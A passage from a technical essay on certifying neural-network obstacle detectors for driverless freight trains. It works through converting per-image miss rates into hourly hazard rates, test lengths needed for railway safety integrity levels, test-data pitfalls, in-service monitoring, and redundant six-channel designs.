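The railway could exclude the inputs that cause errors, along with any similar ones. This is feasible if the system can recognise the condition that causes the errors in some other way. If the network misses trees in thick fog, for instance, the railway could measure visibility and make the train run slowly enough to stop within the visible distance. Exclusion is much harder if the network misses one brown trunk among thousands for no obvious reason, because the railway would need a reliable way of deciding which other images are similar.

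The railway could also insist on a test without any errors, but this would reward suppliers for running small tests. By Braband and Schäbe's formula, 100 test cases without an error show with 95% confidence only that the network fails in less than about 3% of cases. The railway would reject a network with 50 errors in 100,000 representative cases, even though the upper limit on its failure rate is much lower, at about 0.06%. A network that passed might still fail later, during trial operation or in service, and the railway would then face the same problem again.

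Braband and Schäbe conclude that railways will probably have to tolerate some errors, and therefore a certain hazard rate. But they point out that developers have to weight errors by their importance instead of just counting them. For the freight train, missing a person at a level crossing is worse than missing a small branch.

Kläs and colleagues want developers to meet the numerical target and also remove faults as far as reasonably practicable, in line with the British ALARP principle. Developers would then have to justify leaving a known error in place, even if the network's failure rate were well within its limit. If they could correct the error with little effort by adding photographs of brown trunks to the training data, they would have to do so.

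For Delseny and colleagues, the answer depends on how the model's error rate compares with the acceptable rate. If the model's rate is much higher, careful development cannot compensate, and the system needs an independent safeguard that catches the errors. If the two rates are similar, the model can perform the function directly, but its errors and any ordinary development faults must together stay within the acceptable rate. If the model's rate is much lower, ordinary development faults dominate and the existing standards are enough.

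Correcting a known error is also harder than in conventional software. A programmer can change "greater than" to "less than" and leave the other lines alone. Retraining can change millions of parameters, so the new network may report the brown trunk but miss a grey one that the old network detected. The developers then have to estimate p again for the new version.

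## How is an error rate per image converted into failures per hour?

The formula λ = d × p uses the probability p that the network misses an obstacle during a whole encounter, but developers usually measure the network's error rate per image. To convert that rate into failures per hour, they need to know how many images the train takes of each obstacle, how often it encounters one, and whether the network's misses tend to occur together.

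*Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues at Alstom, 2026) lists the hourly hazard rates for the four SILs, notes that AI models typically aim for 80–99% accuracy, and concludes that this falls short of what the SILs require. It doesn't convert the accuracy into an hourly failure rate, and readers can't do so either, because it doesn't specify whether the percentage counts images or objects, how many of the errors are dangerous, or how many demands there are per hour.

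### Accuracy, recall and empty track

Accuracy is the share of all outputs that are correct, and most images from a train show an empty track. Suppose the camera takes ten images a second, and the train meets two obstacles in 24 hours, each visible for nine seconds before it is too late to brake. Only 180 of the day's 864,000 images show an obstacle in time to brake. A network that always reported a clear track would classify about 99.98% of the day's images correctly but miss every obstacle. Another network could have an accuracy of only 95% and still detect every obstacle, if all its errors were false alarms.

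Recall is more useful because it excludes images with nothing to detect. Kläs and colleagues accordingly test their stop-sign component only on images that contain a stop sign. But recall and the false negative rate are still measured per image or per object, not per hour.

Lefebvre Renard and colleagues' conclusion may still be right for the freight train. If the network missed 1% of encounters and the train had two in 24 hours, the rate would be about 8 × 10^-4 dangerous failures per hour, over 8,000 times the target.

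### The steps from image to hazard

The full conversion has four steps:

1. Measure m, the share of images showing an obstacle in which the network misses it.
2. Work out p, the probability that the network misses the obstacle in so many images that the train does not brake in time.
3. Multiply p by d, the number of encounters per hour.
4. Multiply the result by h, the probability that a missed encounter leads to the hazard.

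This gives:

λ = d × p × h

The second step is the hardest. Only images taken before the last possible braking point count. If the freight train runs at 120 km/h and needs 700 metres to stop, and a tree is first recognisable at 1,000 metres, the network has 300 metres, or nine seconds, to report it. At ten images a second, that gives the network 90 chances.

If one report triggers the brakes, p is the probability of missing the tree in all 90 images. If the network either misses the tree in every image or reports it in every image, p equals m. If the misses are independent, p is m^90, which is practically zero for any reasonable network. The same distinction applies to the 0.2% limit that Kläs and colleagues set for stop signs. Their component judges single images, so the limit means 0.2% of stop signs only if the component gets all the images of a sign right or all of them wrong.

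### Marker boards every third of a second

Gabler and Hiremath attempt this conversion for an imagined train protection system that locates the train by reading marker boards beside the track. They propose a false negative rate of no more than 0.001% over any third of a second and equate this with a TFFR of about 9.26 × 10^-10 per hour, which would be slightly stricter than the SIL 4 band.

The error rate per interval should be multiplied by the number of intervals in an hour. An hour contains 10,800 intervals of a third of a second, so if a board were always in view, the network would miss it in 10^-5 × 10,800 = 0.108 intervals per hour, or about one every nine hours. The published figure matches 10^-5 divided by 10,800, which is too low by a factor of more than 100 million.

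Boards are not always in view. Suppose the train passes 60 boards an hour and each is visible for 15 intervals, or five seconds. A board is then in view for 900 intervals an hour, and the network misses it in 9 × 10^-3 of them per hour. The network may still read a board after missing it in one interval, so the rate of missed boards depends on whether errors in successive intervals are independent. If the network either reads a board in all 15 intervals or misses it in all 15, it misses 60 × 10^-5 = 6 × 10^-4 boards per hour, or one in about 1,700 hours. If the errors are independent and one correct reading is enough, the rate is a negligible 60 × (10^-5)^15 = 6 × 10^-74 per hour.

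Real networks are somewhere between these extremes. Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020) model the middle ground simply in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*. In their driving simulations, an object switches at random between detected and undetected. They set the average share of time it spends in each state separately from how long it stays there on average, because losing an object for a long time may matter more than the average error.

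The same model applies to the marker boards. In every row of the table, the network misses 0.001% of intervals. If a run of misses lasts L intervals on average, each miss is followed by another with probability 1 − 1/L, so the probability of missing all 15 intervals is 10^-5 × (1 − 1/L)^14.

| Average length of a run of misses | Missed boards per hour |
|---|---|
| Independent intervals | 6 × 10^-74 |
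| 1.5 intervals (0.5 seconds) | 1.3 × 10^-10 |
| 2 intervals (0.7 seconds) | 3.7 × 10^-8 |
| 3 intervals (1 second) | 2.1 × 10^-6 |
| 15 intervals (5 seconds) | 2.3 × 10^-4 |
| Always the whole approach | 6 × 10^-4 |

Gabler and Hiremath expect the hardware of this system to achieve 10^-9 failures per hour. The network would match that rate if its misses lasted half a second on average, but if they lasted one second, it would miss boards at about 2,000 times that rate. Whether the network matches the hardware therefore depends on the correlation between successive images, which the false negative rate does not measure.

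### Do misses come together?

Successive errors are likely to be strongly correlated. Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, argue that a detector's success depends mainly on features of the object and its surroundings, which hardly change from one moment to the next. In one of their examples, a laser-based detector loses a car for three time steps in a row, probably because the car is far away and black surfaces absorb the laser light.

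Such runs can cause errors in a tracker, which is software that combines detections over time. Suppose the tracker computes a 99.9% probability that the car exists, using a model in which the detector misses the car 5% of the time, independently at each step. After three misses in a row, the probability falls to 11%. If the model allows for misses that persist, the probability falls only to 87.5%.

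Motro and Ghosh chose the persistence in this example instead of measuring it. Allowing for persistent misses made little difference to their trackers' results on a standard tracking score, which has a maximum of 100. The score rose from 86.4 to 86.6 with a strong detector and from 73.4 to 74.7 with a weaker one. This is weak evidence against correlated misses, because the score covers all objects and all kinds of tracking error, while the failure rate depends on the rare objects that the detector misses for a whole approach.

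Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, calculated the effect of consecutive missed detections on a car approaching a stopped car at up to 40 km/h. Their detector processes ten laser scans a second, and in uncrowded scenes it missed the car ahead in 5.2% of the test scans. The tracker drops the stopped car only after nine consecutive misses, and in the worst case a crash becomes unavoidable after five more. The detector therefore has to fail in at least 14 of up to 55 scans to cause a crash.

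Salay and colleagues raised the miss rate to 6.7% to allow for the limited number of test scans. They assumed that misses were independent and calculated a probability of at most 1.15 × 10^-5 per approach. But if the detector missed some cars in every scan and others in none, the probability would be 6.7%, nearly 6,000 times as high. They acknowledge that independence is reasonable only for typical cars. A detector that misses an unusual car once will probably keep missing it.

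Even with independent misses, a small change in the miss rate per scan can greatly change the calculated probability per approach. The team had only 67 test scans of crowded scenes and had to allow for a miss rate of 11%. This is 1.6 times the rate for other scenes, but it makes the probability per approach about 180 times as high. Averaging the miss rate over easy and difficult scenes before converting it would hide most of this risk.

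Salay and colleagues calculate a crash probability of at most 2.2 × 10^-7 for each tenth of a second. An hour contains 36,000 of these intervals, so the limit is about 8 × 10^-3 crashes per hour. The original figure would be in the SIL 2 band only if it were an hourly rate. The real rate should be much lower than the limit if the misses are independent, because the calculation assumes that junctions are 500 metres apart, that a stopped car is at every junction, and that a crash happens whenever the detector misses 14 scans.

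### When a missed object becomes a hazard

For the freight train's detection system, a missed encounter is itself the hazard, so h is 1. For the railway as a whole, h can be lower, for example if someone reports the tree and the signaller stops the train.

Many missed objects are harmless because they are not in the way. *The missing link* therefore counts only misses of the car directly ahead. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) applies the same case to another detector and counts a miss as hazardous only inside a defined region of the image. For the train, a missed person on the track should count, but not one on a footpath beside the line.

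In *MTBF Model for AVs*, Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022) multiply a self-driving car's rate of perception errors by the probability that the car is in a situation where such an error causes a collision. For motorway driving in Germany, they find that the error rate must be below 10^-5 for an average of a million hours between collisions. The probability has no unit, so the 10^-5 must be a rate per hour. Treating it as a rate per image, at ten images a second, would allow 36,000 times too many errors.

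Oboril and colleagues also count a wrong distance as dangerous if it stops the car from braking when it should. The railway equivalent would be a network that detects the tree but places it on the neighbouring track. A test that checks only whether the network detected the tree would record this as a success.

Multiplying d by p assumes that errors and dangerous situations occur independently. On a railway, storms can raise both d and p, so a supplier who multiplies a yearly average of encounters by a miss rate measured mostly in good weather will get a result that is too low.

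### How often may the freight train's network miss?

The conversion also works backwards from the target. Gleirscher and colleagues assume two encounters a day, or 2/24 per hour. With the target of 10^-7 per hour and h = 1, the network may miss:

p = 10^-7 / (2/24) = 1.2 × 10^-6 per encounter

That is about one encounter in 830,000. The earlier example, with one obstacle in 10,000 hours, allowed one miss in 1,000. The limits differ so much partly because Gleirscher and colleagues also count occasions when the detector receives degraded images, for instance in dense fog. Either definition of an encounter can work, but the supplier has to use the same one for d and p. If d includes fog and the supplier measures p only in clear weather, multiplying them does not give a valid failure rate.

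Gleirscher and colleagues use error rates for image classification directly as misses per encounter. They report that published rates at the time were no lower than 2%, and they use 4% in their example. At that rate, a single network would have 3.3 × 10^-3 dangerous failures per hour, about 33,000 times the target.

This is pessimistic if the network gets several useful images of each obstacle. If errors in different images were independent and one detection were enough, five images would reduce the probability of missing an obstacle to 0.04^5, or about 10^-7 per encounter. The train takes 90 images in nine seconds, but they show the same tree in the same light from nearly the same angle. If the network misses the same 4% of trees in every image, taking images faster will not help.

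Braking after a single report would also cause many unnecessary stops. If the network wrongly reported an obstacle in one image out of 10,000, the train would brake 3.6 times an hour. Designers may therefore require several reports in a row before the train brakes, but this makes p larger. It can even make p exceed m, because the network can report the tree in most images and still never produce enough consecutive reports.

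The supplier can measure p directly instead of estimating the correlation. The developers would record complete approaches, run the network on them with its actual braking rule, and count the approaches in which it does not command the brakes in time. The result includes the effect of any correlation, but each approach counts as only one test, even though it contains 90 images.

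## How much testing would show that a learned model meets its target?

Once the developers test complete approaches, they have to decide how many are enough. They can count misses in only a limited number of approaches, and a poor network may pass a short test by luck.

### Thirty million hours without a miss

Suppose the network misses obstacles at a constant rate of λ per hour. It then gets through T hours of testing without a miss with probability e^(−λT). The railway picks a confidence level C, such as 95%, and makes the test long enough that a network exactly at the limit would pass with a probability of only 1 − C:

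e^(−λT) = 1 − C, so T = −ln(1 − C) / λ

At 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is about 3, so a target of 10^-7 per hour requires 3 × 10^7 hours without a miss. A fleet of 1,000 freight trains, each running 4,000 hours a year, would take 7.5 years to run that long. At 99% confidence, the test would take 4.6 × 10^7 hours, or 11.5 years. The car industry's standard ISO 26262 requires only 70% confidence, according to *The Math Behind Proven in Use*, a blog post by the chip maker Analog Devices. At that level, the test would take 1.2 × 10^7 hours, or three years.

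A similar rule applies to single decisions. If a network misses each obstacle with probability p, it detects n independent obstacles in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this probability to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. *The application of artificial intelligence in railway technology for safety-relevant applications* (Braband and Schäbe, 2022) uses this rule for testing a trained model as a black box.

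If the freight train has two encounters a day, its network may miss about one in 830,000, so the test needs about 2.5 million independent encounters without a miss. If it meets one obstacle in 10,000 hours, the network may miss one in 1,000, and 3,000 encounters are enough. Either test would take 3 × 10^7 hours in normal service. On a test track, developers can place obstacles and skip the empty hours in between, so the test is much shorter when encounters are rare. But the supplier has to know how rare they are. If trains meet obstacles twice as often as the supplier assumed, the network needs 6,000 encounters without a miss instead of 3,000.

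A network exactly at the target would be expected to miss three times in 3 × 10^7 hours, so it would fail the test 95% of the time. To have a 90% chance of passing, a supplier would need a network with a true rate of about 3.5 × 10^-9 per hour, 28 times better than the target.

### What happens after a miss?

One miss does not rule out a rate of 10^-7 per hour, but it makes the test longer. The general formula, which Analog Devices takes from ISO 26262, uses the chi-squared distribution, a standard statistical table. For f misses:

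T = χ²(C; 2f + 2) / (2λ)

| Misses in the test | Hours needed at 95% confidence | Years for 1,000 trains | Encounters at two a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 × 10^7 | 7.5 | 2.5 million |
| 1 | 4.7 × 10^7 | 12 | 4.0 million |
| 2 | 6.3 × 10^7 | 16 | 5.2 million |
| 5 | 1.1 × 10^8 | 26 | 8.8 million |

The supplier should decide before the test how many misses to allow. If it plans to allow none and extends the test to 4.7 × 10^7 hours only after seeing one, a network exactly at the limit has two chances to pass, and the confidence falls from 95% to about 92%.

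Analog Devices mentions that some engineers do not accept any systematic failure in such a test. They would correct the fault and start counting again from zero. Restarting the count can make fixing a fault take more testing than leaving it in place. If the first miss comes after 2.9 × 10^7 hours, the supplier can leave the network unchanged and run it for another 1.8 × 10^7 hours, or retrain it and run the new version for 3 × 10^7 hours.

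### How many hours for each SIL?

In *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, Ladkin (2015) applies the formula to the highest rate that each SIL allows. According to Analog Devices, a table in IEC 61508 uses the lowest rate in each SIL's band instead, which makes every test ten times as long. This may be because the tested component is only part of a safety function and should account for only a tenth of the function's allowed failure rate.

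| Level | Failure-free hours for the highest rate in the band | Failure-free hours for the lowest rate in the band |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 3 × 10^5 | 3 × 10^6 |
| SIL 2 | 3 × 10^6 | 3 × 10^7 |
| SIL 3 | 3 × 10^7 | 3 × 10^8 |
| SIL 4 | 3 × 10^8 | 3 × 10^9 |

In their 2020 paper, Braband and Schäbe give 3 × 10^6 failure-free hours for SIL 1 and 3 × 10^8 for SIL 4. The SIL 1 figure matches the right-hand column and the SIL 4 figure matches the left-hand column, so neither convention gives both. They took the figures from a 2018 book chapter and do not comment on the mismatch, so one of the figures may be a mistake. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015) cites IEC 61508 as requiring 300,000 hours for SIL 1, which matches the left-hand column.

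Schäbe and Braband report that the 2003 edition of EN 50129 recommended only one million operating hours and at least two years of experience for a claim of high confidence at SIL 3 or SIL 4, without explaining the number. By the formula, a million hours without a failure support a rate no lower than 3 × 10^-6 per hour, which is in the SIL 1 band.

Few suppliers can collect the hours in either column for the higher levels. A 2013 message to a system safety mailing list, *Qualifying SW as "proven in use"*, reported that most people in the discussion thought it implausible that companies would have enough good data even for SIL 2. Braband and Schäbe conclude that tests or operating experience can demonstrate the target only for low levels, such as SIL 1. For higher levels, they want engineers to derive the error probability from an analytical model, which describes mathematically how the data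 arise.

Engineers already do this for data transmission, where they can calculate how often random noise will turn one valid message into another. Braband and Schäbe expect it to be easier for data with a known physical structure, such as some sensor data, and for learning methods simpler than neural networks. They ask researchers to solve a small version of the problem by proving that a program that separates two groups of points on a flat surface meets a SIL. Nobody has a comparable model for photographs of fallen trees. Braband and Schäbe's conclusion therefore rules out testing for most railway targets but gives no usable alternative for obstacle detection.

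### The limits described in 1993

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) argued that no statistical method can demonstrate the rates required of life-critical software in a practical time. For a rate of 10^-9 per hour, the formula gives 3 × 10^9 hours, or 750 years for the fleet of 1,000 trains. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) names this paper and another from 1993 as the standard works on the problem.

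Butler and Finelli also examined two possible shortcuts. Reliability growth models predict future failures from how failures become rarer as programmers remove faults, but at very low failure rates they need almost as much testing. Running several separately written programs side by side would help if the programs failed independently, but confirming that would also take far too long.

The other paper, by Littlewood and Strigini, examined how well a failure-free test predicts future reliability. Suppose that every failure rate seemed equally likely before the test. After T hours without a failure, the chance of running another s hours without one is then T / (T + s). If the 1,000 trains run for 7.5 years without a miss, they have only a 50% chance of running another 7.5 years without one.

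That starting assumption is very pessimistic because it gives no credit for what the engineers knew before the test. Ladkin and Littlewood accept that knowledge of the design is usually needed alongside the statistics, but add that it is rarely enough by itself.

### Adding what engineers believed before the test

At 95% confidence, the formula guarantees only that a network worse than the limit would pass at most one test in 20. Ladkin describes this confidence as a chance of more than 19 in 20 that the claim is true, which the formula doesn't guarantee. If nearly all networks are worse than the limit, most of those that pass will be bad networks that passed by luck. To calculate the chance that a particular network is good, an engineer needs a prior probability, assigned before the test, and Bayes' theorem to update it.

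Engineers can rarely justify a complete prior belief, with a probability for every possible failure rate. With conservative Bayesian inference, they need to justify only one or two statements about that belief, and the rest is filled in in the least favourable way. Ladkin and Littlewood refer to work of this kind, which combines operating history with evidence that a program is free of faults.

For a neural network, complete freedom from faults is not believable, but a weaker statement may be. Suppose the engineers are 90% sure before the test that the freight train's network has at most 10^-8 misses per hour, ten times better than the target. They make no statement about the other 10%. The calculation then assumes the worst:

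1. If the network is good, its rate is exactly 10^-8, the value most likely to produce an unlucky miss.
2. If it is bad, its rate is just above 10^-7, where a bad network is most likely to pass.
3. The odds that it is good start at 9 to 1. Each hour without a miss multiplies them by e^(0.9 × 10^-7), so after T hours they are 9 × e^(0.9 × 10^-7 × T).
4. A probability of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, which the network reaches after 8.3 × 10^6 hours.

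The 1,000 trains would need 2.1 years instead of 7.5. The saving depends almost entirely on the prior belief:

| Belief before the test that the rate is at most 10^-8 | Failure-free hours needed for a 95% belief in 10^-7 | Years for 1,000 trains |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.3 × 10^7 | 8.2 |
| 75% | 2.1 × 10^7 | 5.1 |
| 90% | 8.3 × 10^6 | 2.1 |
| 95% | 0 | 0 |

The engineers' prior belief does not shorten the test at all in the first row, and in the last row they already believe what the test is supposed to show. A supplier therefore needs strong earlier evidence to gain much from this method.

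For a conventional program, that evidence might come from a mathematical proof or from the record of earlier products by the same team, but it is much harder to find for a neural network. Kläs and colleagues consider careful construction and analysis necessary for reaching the target, but do not count them as evidence of how often the remaining faults will cause failures. If they are right, a supplier has little basis for being 90% sure of a rate that nobody has measured. An assessor might reasonably accept the method after a long record with earlier versions of the same network, but not for the first version.

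### When do the hours count?

All these calculations assume that failures form a Poisson process, meaning that they occur independently and at a constant average rate. Schäbe and Braband justify this assumption for software with a theorem about rare events. If a program contains many faults, and external inputs trigger each of them rarely, randomly and independently, the combined failures form approximately a Poisson process. The conditions of use must also stay the same, and the program must restart and carry on after a failure.

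Their example of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses, shows how little a good record may prove. They estimate that the machines had performed about 50,000 treatments without an accident before the first one in June 1985. They in effect count each treatment as an hour, so this record was a sixth of the 300,000 hours needed for SIL 1. By the rule of three, it supported an upper limit of 6 × 10^-5 accidents per treatment. By January 1987, there had been six accidents in an estimated 100,000 treatments, which is the same rate, so anyone who had calculated the limit would have had a fair warning.

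One of the machine's faults appeared only when an operator entered an unusual sequence of keystrokes within eight seconds. The fault had been in the program from the start, but operators needed practice to type that fast, so the danger could grow as they gained experience.

A record of operation without failures can be worthless as evidence that software will work in a new environment. Engineers reused software from the Ariane 4 rocket in Ariane 5. On Ariane 5's test flight in 1996, stronger sideways acceleration produced a number too large for the program, and both the main and backup computers crashed. Schäbe and Braband assume for their example that the software never failed in Ariane 4's 116 missions between 1988 and 2003, but even that record could not have justified using it in Ariane 5.

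Ladkin and Littlewood set stricter conditions than Schäbe and Braband, who want to make engineers' work easy as long as assessors check the basic requirements. Ladkin and Littlewood require the distribution of inputs in future use to be identical to that in the test, not just similar. For example, some programs have a maintenance mode in which they stop performing their safety function, and a particular combination of inputs switches it on. If this combination never occurs in the recorded history but occasionally occurs in the new application, the program will fail there, even if the two sets of inputs are otherwise the same.

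They also warn about influences that nobody has recorded. The developers of one program assured its assessors that it did not depend on satellite navigation, but it soon stopped working properly when the assessors switched on a jammer. A neural network could depend on something equally unexpected, such as the colour of the gravel on the test lines.

However, Ladkin and Littlewood seem to ask for too much when they say that exactly the same inputs must occur again. No two photographs of a railway are identical, but the rule of three is still valid if the developers choose test encounters at random from the population that the trains will meet in future.

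Another of Ladkin's conditions is that the outcome of one encounter must not depend on earlier ones. An obstacle detector meets this condition quite easily if the network uses only the last few seconds of images. Counting encounters is safer than counting hours, because the network can fail dangerously only during an encounter with an obstacle.

The condition that people notice every failure is harder to meet. A driverless train can push a branch aside without anyone knowing that the network missed it. If people notice only half of the misses, the test has to run twice as long, for 6 × 10^7 hours without a noticed miss. To find more of the misses, the supplier could have people or a second sensor check the recordings, or could inspect the front of each train for damage.

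### Problems with the test data

The easiest way to collect realistic encounters is to install the cameras on trains that still have drivers. Braband and Schäbe suggest running a trained model alongside existing operations without letting it make decisions, while the developers compare its outputs with the correct answers. This gives images from real lines, but even 2.5 million encounters can be misleading.

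The sample may lack some kinds of obstacle. Suppose one encounter in 830,000 involves a fallen overhead wire, the sample contains no such encounters, and the network misses every fallen wire. Those misses alone would use up the network's entire allowance. If only other lines have overhead wires, the developers cannot correct the problem by collecting more encounters on the lines already sampled.

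Near-duplicate images make a sample look larger than it is. If 2.5 million images come from approaches with 90 images each, the developers have tested only about 28,000 approaches. If the network misses none of them, the test supports an upper limit on the miss rate of about 1.1 × 10^-4 per encounter, 90 times the allowed value. Near-duplicates shared between the training and test data are worse. If the developers train the network on one image of a tree and test it on another taken a tenth of a second later, the network may detect the tree only because it learned from almost the same picture.

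People also label some images wrongly. Kläs and colleagues calculate the effect for their stop-sign component, which is allowed to miss up to 0.2% of signs. To show with 99.99% confidence that it meets this target, the developers must find fewer than 149 misses in 100,000 test images. If one label in 1,000 is wrong, and each wrong label hides a miss, they must find fewer than 64. Kläs and colleagues recommend having several people label the same images and estimating the rate of labeling errors from their disagreements.

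For the freight train, the same label error rate of one in 1,000 would be about 800 times the network's allowance of 1.2 × 10^-6, so by this worst-case reasoning no number of test images would be enough to show that the network meets it. The developers could reduce the problem by placing the obstacles themselves, because they would then know what was on the track without relying on labels.

Simulation can produce as many encounters as the developers want. Braband and Schäbe consider it suitable in principle, but warn against merely inflating the original sample. Drawing the same images repeatedly adds almost no information. Cutting up recorded sensor sequences and recombining them can produce new cases, and a model fitted to the data can generate more if the model is right.

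A network that detects 2.5 million simulated obstacles has met the target only in the simulator. To apply the result to real operation, the supplier has to show that the network misses real obstacles no more often than simulated ones. For example, if the simulator leaves out wet leaves on the lens, and they cause one miss in 100,000 real encounters, the true miss rate is about eight times the limit. Comparing a few thousand real encounters with their simulated versions would probably not reveal the difference.

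### Collecting coupons

Gleirscher and colleagues consider simple counting unsuitable for very small probabilities and propose a test based on the coupon collector's problem. The problem is to find how many random draws it takes to get every coupon in a series. For 100 equally common coupons, the average is about 519 draws.

The coupons are classes of images that the network reports as obstacles. Two images belong to the same class if a gradual change can turn one into the other without altering the network's output along the way. The developers would find these classes by analysing the trained network mathematically. The test then has three steps:

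1. The developers draw random photographs of obstacles from a large database until every class has come up at least once. If many photographs fit no class, the network has failed to recognise those obstacles, so the developers retrain it and begin again.
2. They repeat such runs to estimate how common each class is.
3. They suppose that there is one more group of obstacles, with probability p_u, which the network never reports. They calculate how many runs would almost certainly include a member of this group. If none appears, they conclude that no such group exists.

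The method uses information from inside the network, which ordinary counting does not, and it can show developers which kinds of obstacle their tests have not yet covered. But it does not seem to reduce the number of samples needed. The chance that n random photographs contain no member of the hidden group is (1 − p_u)^n, as in the rule of three. To rule out a group with a probability of 1.2 × 10^-6 at 95% confidence, developers still need 2.5 million independent photographs. They may need more, because a run cannot end until the rarest known class has appeared, and a class that accounts for one obstacle in ten million takes ten million draws on average to appear.

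Gleirscher and colleagues do not give a sample size for a real network and leave a detailed study of the costs for later. Their hazard calculation does not require such a small probability, because it assumes that a single channel misses 4% of obstacles and uses several channels to reach the target. By the rule of three, 75 obstacles without a miss are enough to support an upper limit of 4% on the miss rate.

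### A new version starts from zero

Schäbe and Braband treat a program as a different component after a bug fix, so its earlier hours no longer count. This applies even more strongly to retraining, which can change every parameter. If the supplier releases a new network every year, each version collects only 4 million hours on the 1,000 trains. Even with no misses, that supports a rate of only 7.5 × 10^-7 per hour, which is 7.5 times the target. A supplier that retrains often may therefore never be able to show that its network meets the target.

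Recordings of earlier approaches reduce this problem. The network's output did not affect where the tree stood, so the developers can run the new version on the old recordings in a few days. They could not do this with a system whose output changes its later sensor input, such as one that steers around obstacles.

But the recordings become weaker evidence each time the developers use them. If the old version missed 12 obstacles and the developers keep adjusting the new one until it detects all 12, the perfect result no longer shows how often it will miss obstacles outside the recordings. Kläs and colleagues require test data that nobody used to train or optimise the model. A supplier that expects to retrain could reserve a separate part of its recordings for testing each version, but it would then have to collect several times as many encounters. Developers using Gleirscher and colleagues'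 method also have to repeat the runs after retraining, because its classes are specific to one network.

### Noticing that the rate has doubled

Even a good test covers only the conditions at the time, so the railway has to keep monitoring the system in service. Counting accidents or missed obstacles would reveal a change too slowly. At 10^-7 per hour, the 1,000 trains have an average of 0.4 misses a year. If that rate doubled to 0.8, the operator would need to count misses for 23 years to have an 80% chance of noticing, with a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing had changed. It would expect about nine misses in that period at the original rate, and should raise the alarm if it counts 15 or more.

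Safety performance indicators (SPIs) are more useful if they measure more frequent events. For example, the operator could count late reports, where the network recognises an obstacle less than two seconds before the last possible braking point.

| What the operator counts | Normal rate per train-hour | Normal number a year for 1,000 trains | Time to notice a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed obstacles | 10^-7 | 0.4 | 23 years |
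| Late reports, if rare | 10^-5 | 40 | 12 weeks |
| Late reports, if common | 10^-4 | 400 | 8 days |

The rates of late reports are invented, but the time needed to notice a doubling is always inversely proportional to how often the events occur. By the same calculation, a single route-setting system that just meets Gabler and Hiremath's SPI of one unsafe command per 1,000 hours would need to run for about a year before its operator could expect to notice that the rate had doubled.

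A safety performance indicator (SPI) gives a useful warning only if it rises with the danger. Late obstacle reports probably increase when a lens gets dirty, because the network then recognises most obstacles later. They would not increase if a contractor introduced a trolley that the network never recognises. The operator therefore needs some indicators that do not depend on the network's own reports, such as marks on the front of the train or obstacles that track workers find after a train has passed.

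An average over the fleet's whole history can also mask a recent rise in the failure rate. Suppose the fleet runs for 3 × 10^7 hours without a miss, and then the rate rises to 10^-6 per hour. A year later, the trains have probably missed about four obstacles. The average over all the hours since the start is then 1.2 × 10^-7 per hour, which still looks close to the target. The rate for the last year alone is 10^-6, ten times the target. Separate figures for each line also help, because an operator who looks only at the fleet average can miss a new danger on one line.

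### Models that keep learning

Braband and Schäbe leave out models that continue to learn in service because they find the problem far more complicated. Such a model changes before it can accumulate enough operating hours. If all 1,000 trains receive a new version every night, each version runs for about 11,000 hours in total. Even with no misses, the lowest rate those hours can support is 2.7 × 10^-4 per hour, over 2,000 times the target. If every train learns separately, each version runs for only about 11 hours.

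The supplier could instead try to make a claim about the whole series of versions. Schäbe and Braband mention models for software whose failure rate changes over time, and these would suit a network that improved steadily. But a network that learns from its own service can also get worse, so past improvement would be a poor guide to the next version. For example, months of empty track could make the network less likely to report an obstacle.

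It is more practical to keep the parameters fixed on the trains and to train new versions elsewhere on the images the trains collect. The developers can then test each version on recordings kept out of training before installing it.

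## Can several imperfect models together meet the target?

Showing that a network misses at most 4% of obstacles takes far fewer test encounters than showing that it meets the target on its own. If several such networks watch the track and miss obstacles independently, the supplier can multiply their miss probabilities to get a very small combined probability without a very long test. Gleirscher and colleagues based their case for the driverless freight train on this idea, with cameras as the only sensors.

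### Six channels watching one track

The design has three modules with two channels each. A channel is a camera with its own computer and software. In each module, one channel uses a neural network and the other uses a conventional image-processing program, although both could instead use neural networks that were trained differently. The module reports an obstacle if either channel does. If the channels give different distances, the module reports the shorter one.

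A final voter compares the outputs of the three modules and brakes the train as soon as they disagree. As long as the electronics work, the train therefore continues towards an obstacle only if all six channels miss it.

The fault tree starts from the worst output of a single module, which is to report "no obstacle" when an obstacle is present. In one branch, the two channels disagree, but a brief hardware disturbance makes the module's voter ignore the warning. In another branch, both channels fail at once, because either both cameras deliver bad images or both programs misread good ones. Gleirscher and colleagues assume that SIL 4 development has removed all systematic faults except the misses of the two recognition programs. They also give the channels separate cameras, processor boards, power supplies and wiring, so that hardware faults stay independent.

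They accept that bad weather can affect both cameras. In thick fog, they expect a camera to detect that successive images are identical and contain no shapes. In snow or a sandstorm, it should detect that the image is only noise. If at least one channel reports either problem, the train stops. These checks work better in very bad conditions than in moderately bad ones. In thin fog, a camera might show the rails clearly for 500 metres but not a tree 800 metres away. The tree could then come into view too late for a train that needs 700 metres to stop. The images would still change and contain shapes, so neither check would detect a problem.

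### From 4% to 3.4 × 10^-10 per hour

Gleirscher and colleagues quantify the fault tree with a Markov model, which describes a system as a set of states and gives the rate of each move from one state to another. The next move depends only on the current state. Each run begins with either an obstacle or degraded images. Both channels then record an image, interpret it and send the result to the voter, and any of these steps can fail. A program called a model checker adds up the probabilities of all the paths that end in an unnoticed miss. The channels' miss probabilities remain symbols in the result, so a supplier can insert better values later.

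Faults in the cameras and voters turn out to matter very little. The result is almost entirely a product of the channels' miss probabilities:

1. Each channel misses 4% of obstacles.
2. A module misses an obstacle if both channels do, with probability 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016.
3. All three modules miss it with probability 0.0016^3 = 4.1 × 10^-9.
4. With two encounters a day, the hazard rate is 4.1 × 10^-9 × 2/24 = 3.4 × 10^-10 per hour.

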